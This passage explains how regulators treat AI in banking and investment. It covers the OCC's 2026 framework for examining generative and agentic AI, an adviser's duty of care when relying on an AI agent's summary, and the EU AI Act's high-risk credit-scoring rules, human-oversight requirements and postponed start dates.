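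On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. It adds no new requirements, as the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains, but it shows what examiners may look for, such as human approval for consequential decisions and records that allow a bank to reconstruct what an AI system did. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), describes it as a graduated model, in which oversight intensifies as the potential consequences grow.

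Investment advisers in the United States owe their clients a duty of care under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In its 2019 interpretation of that duty, the Securities and Exchange Commission says that advisers must investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. An adviser who traded clients' money on the prepaid-expenses rule after reading only the agent's summary would find it hard to show that they had investigated enough. A firm that trades only its own money doesn't owe this duty because it has no clients.

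The European Union's AI Act will impose binding rules on some credit scoring. It classes AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes. A rule about companies' prepaid expenses would probably fall outside that category, unless the bank also applied it to people who borrow in their own name.

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables these people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limitations, notice unexpected performance and remain aware of *automation bias* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). This is a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output (text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Awareness may not be enough, since the professionals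 in Gu and colleagues' study knew to look for errors and still missed some.

These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring. A private bank's system already in service by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

The same regulation makes it easier to check whether a pattern stands in for a protected characteristic. For example, a bank can't compare refusal rates by ethnic origin without data on ethnic origin, and EU law normally restricts the use of such data. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process it to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The regulation extends that permission to organisations that use these systems, such as banks, and to providers and users of other AI systems.
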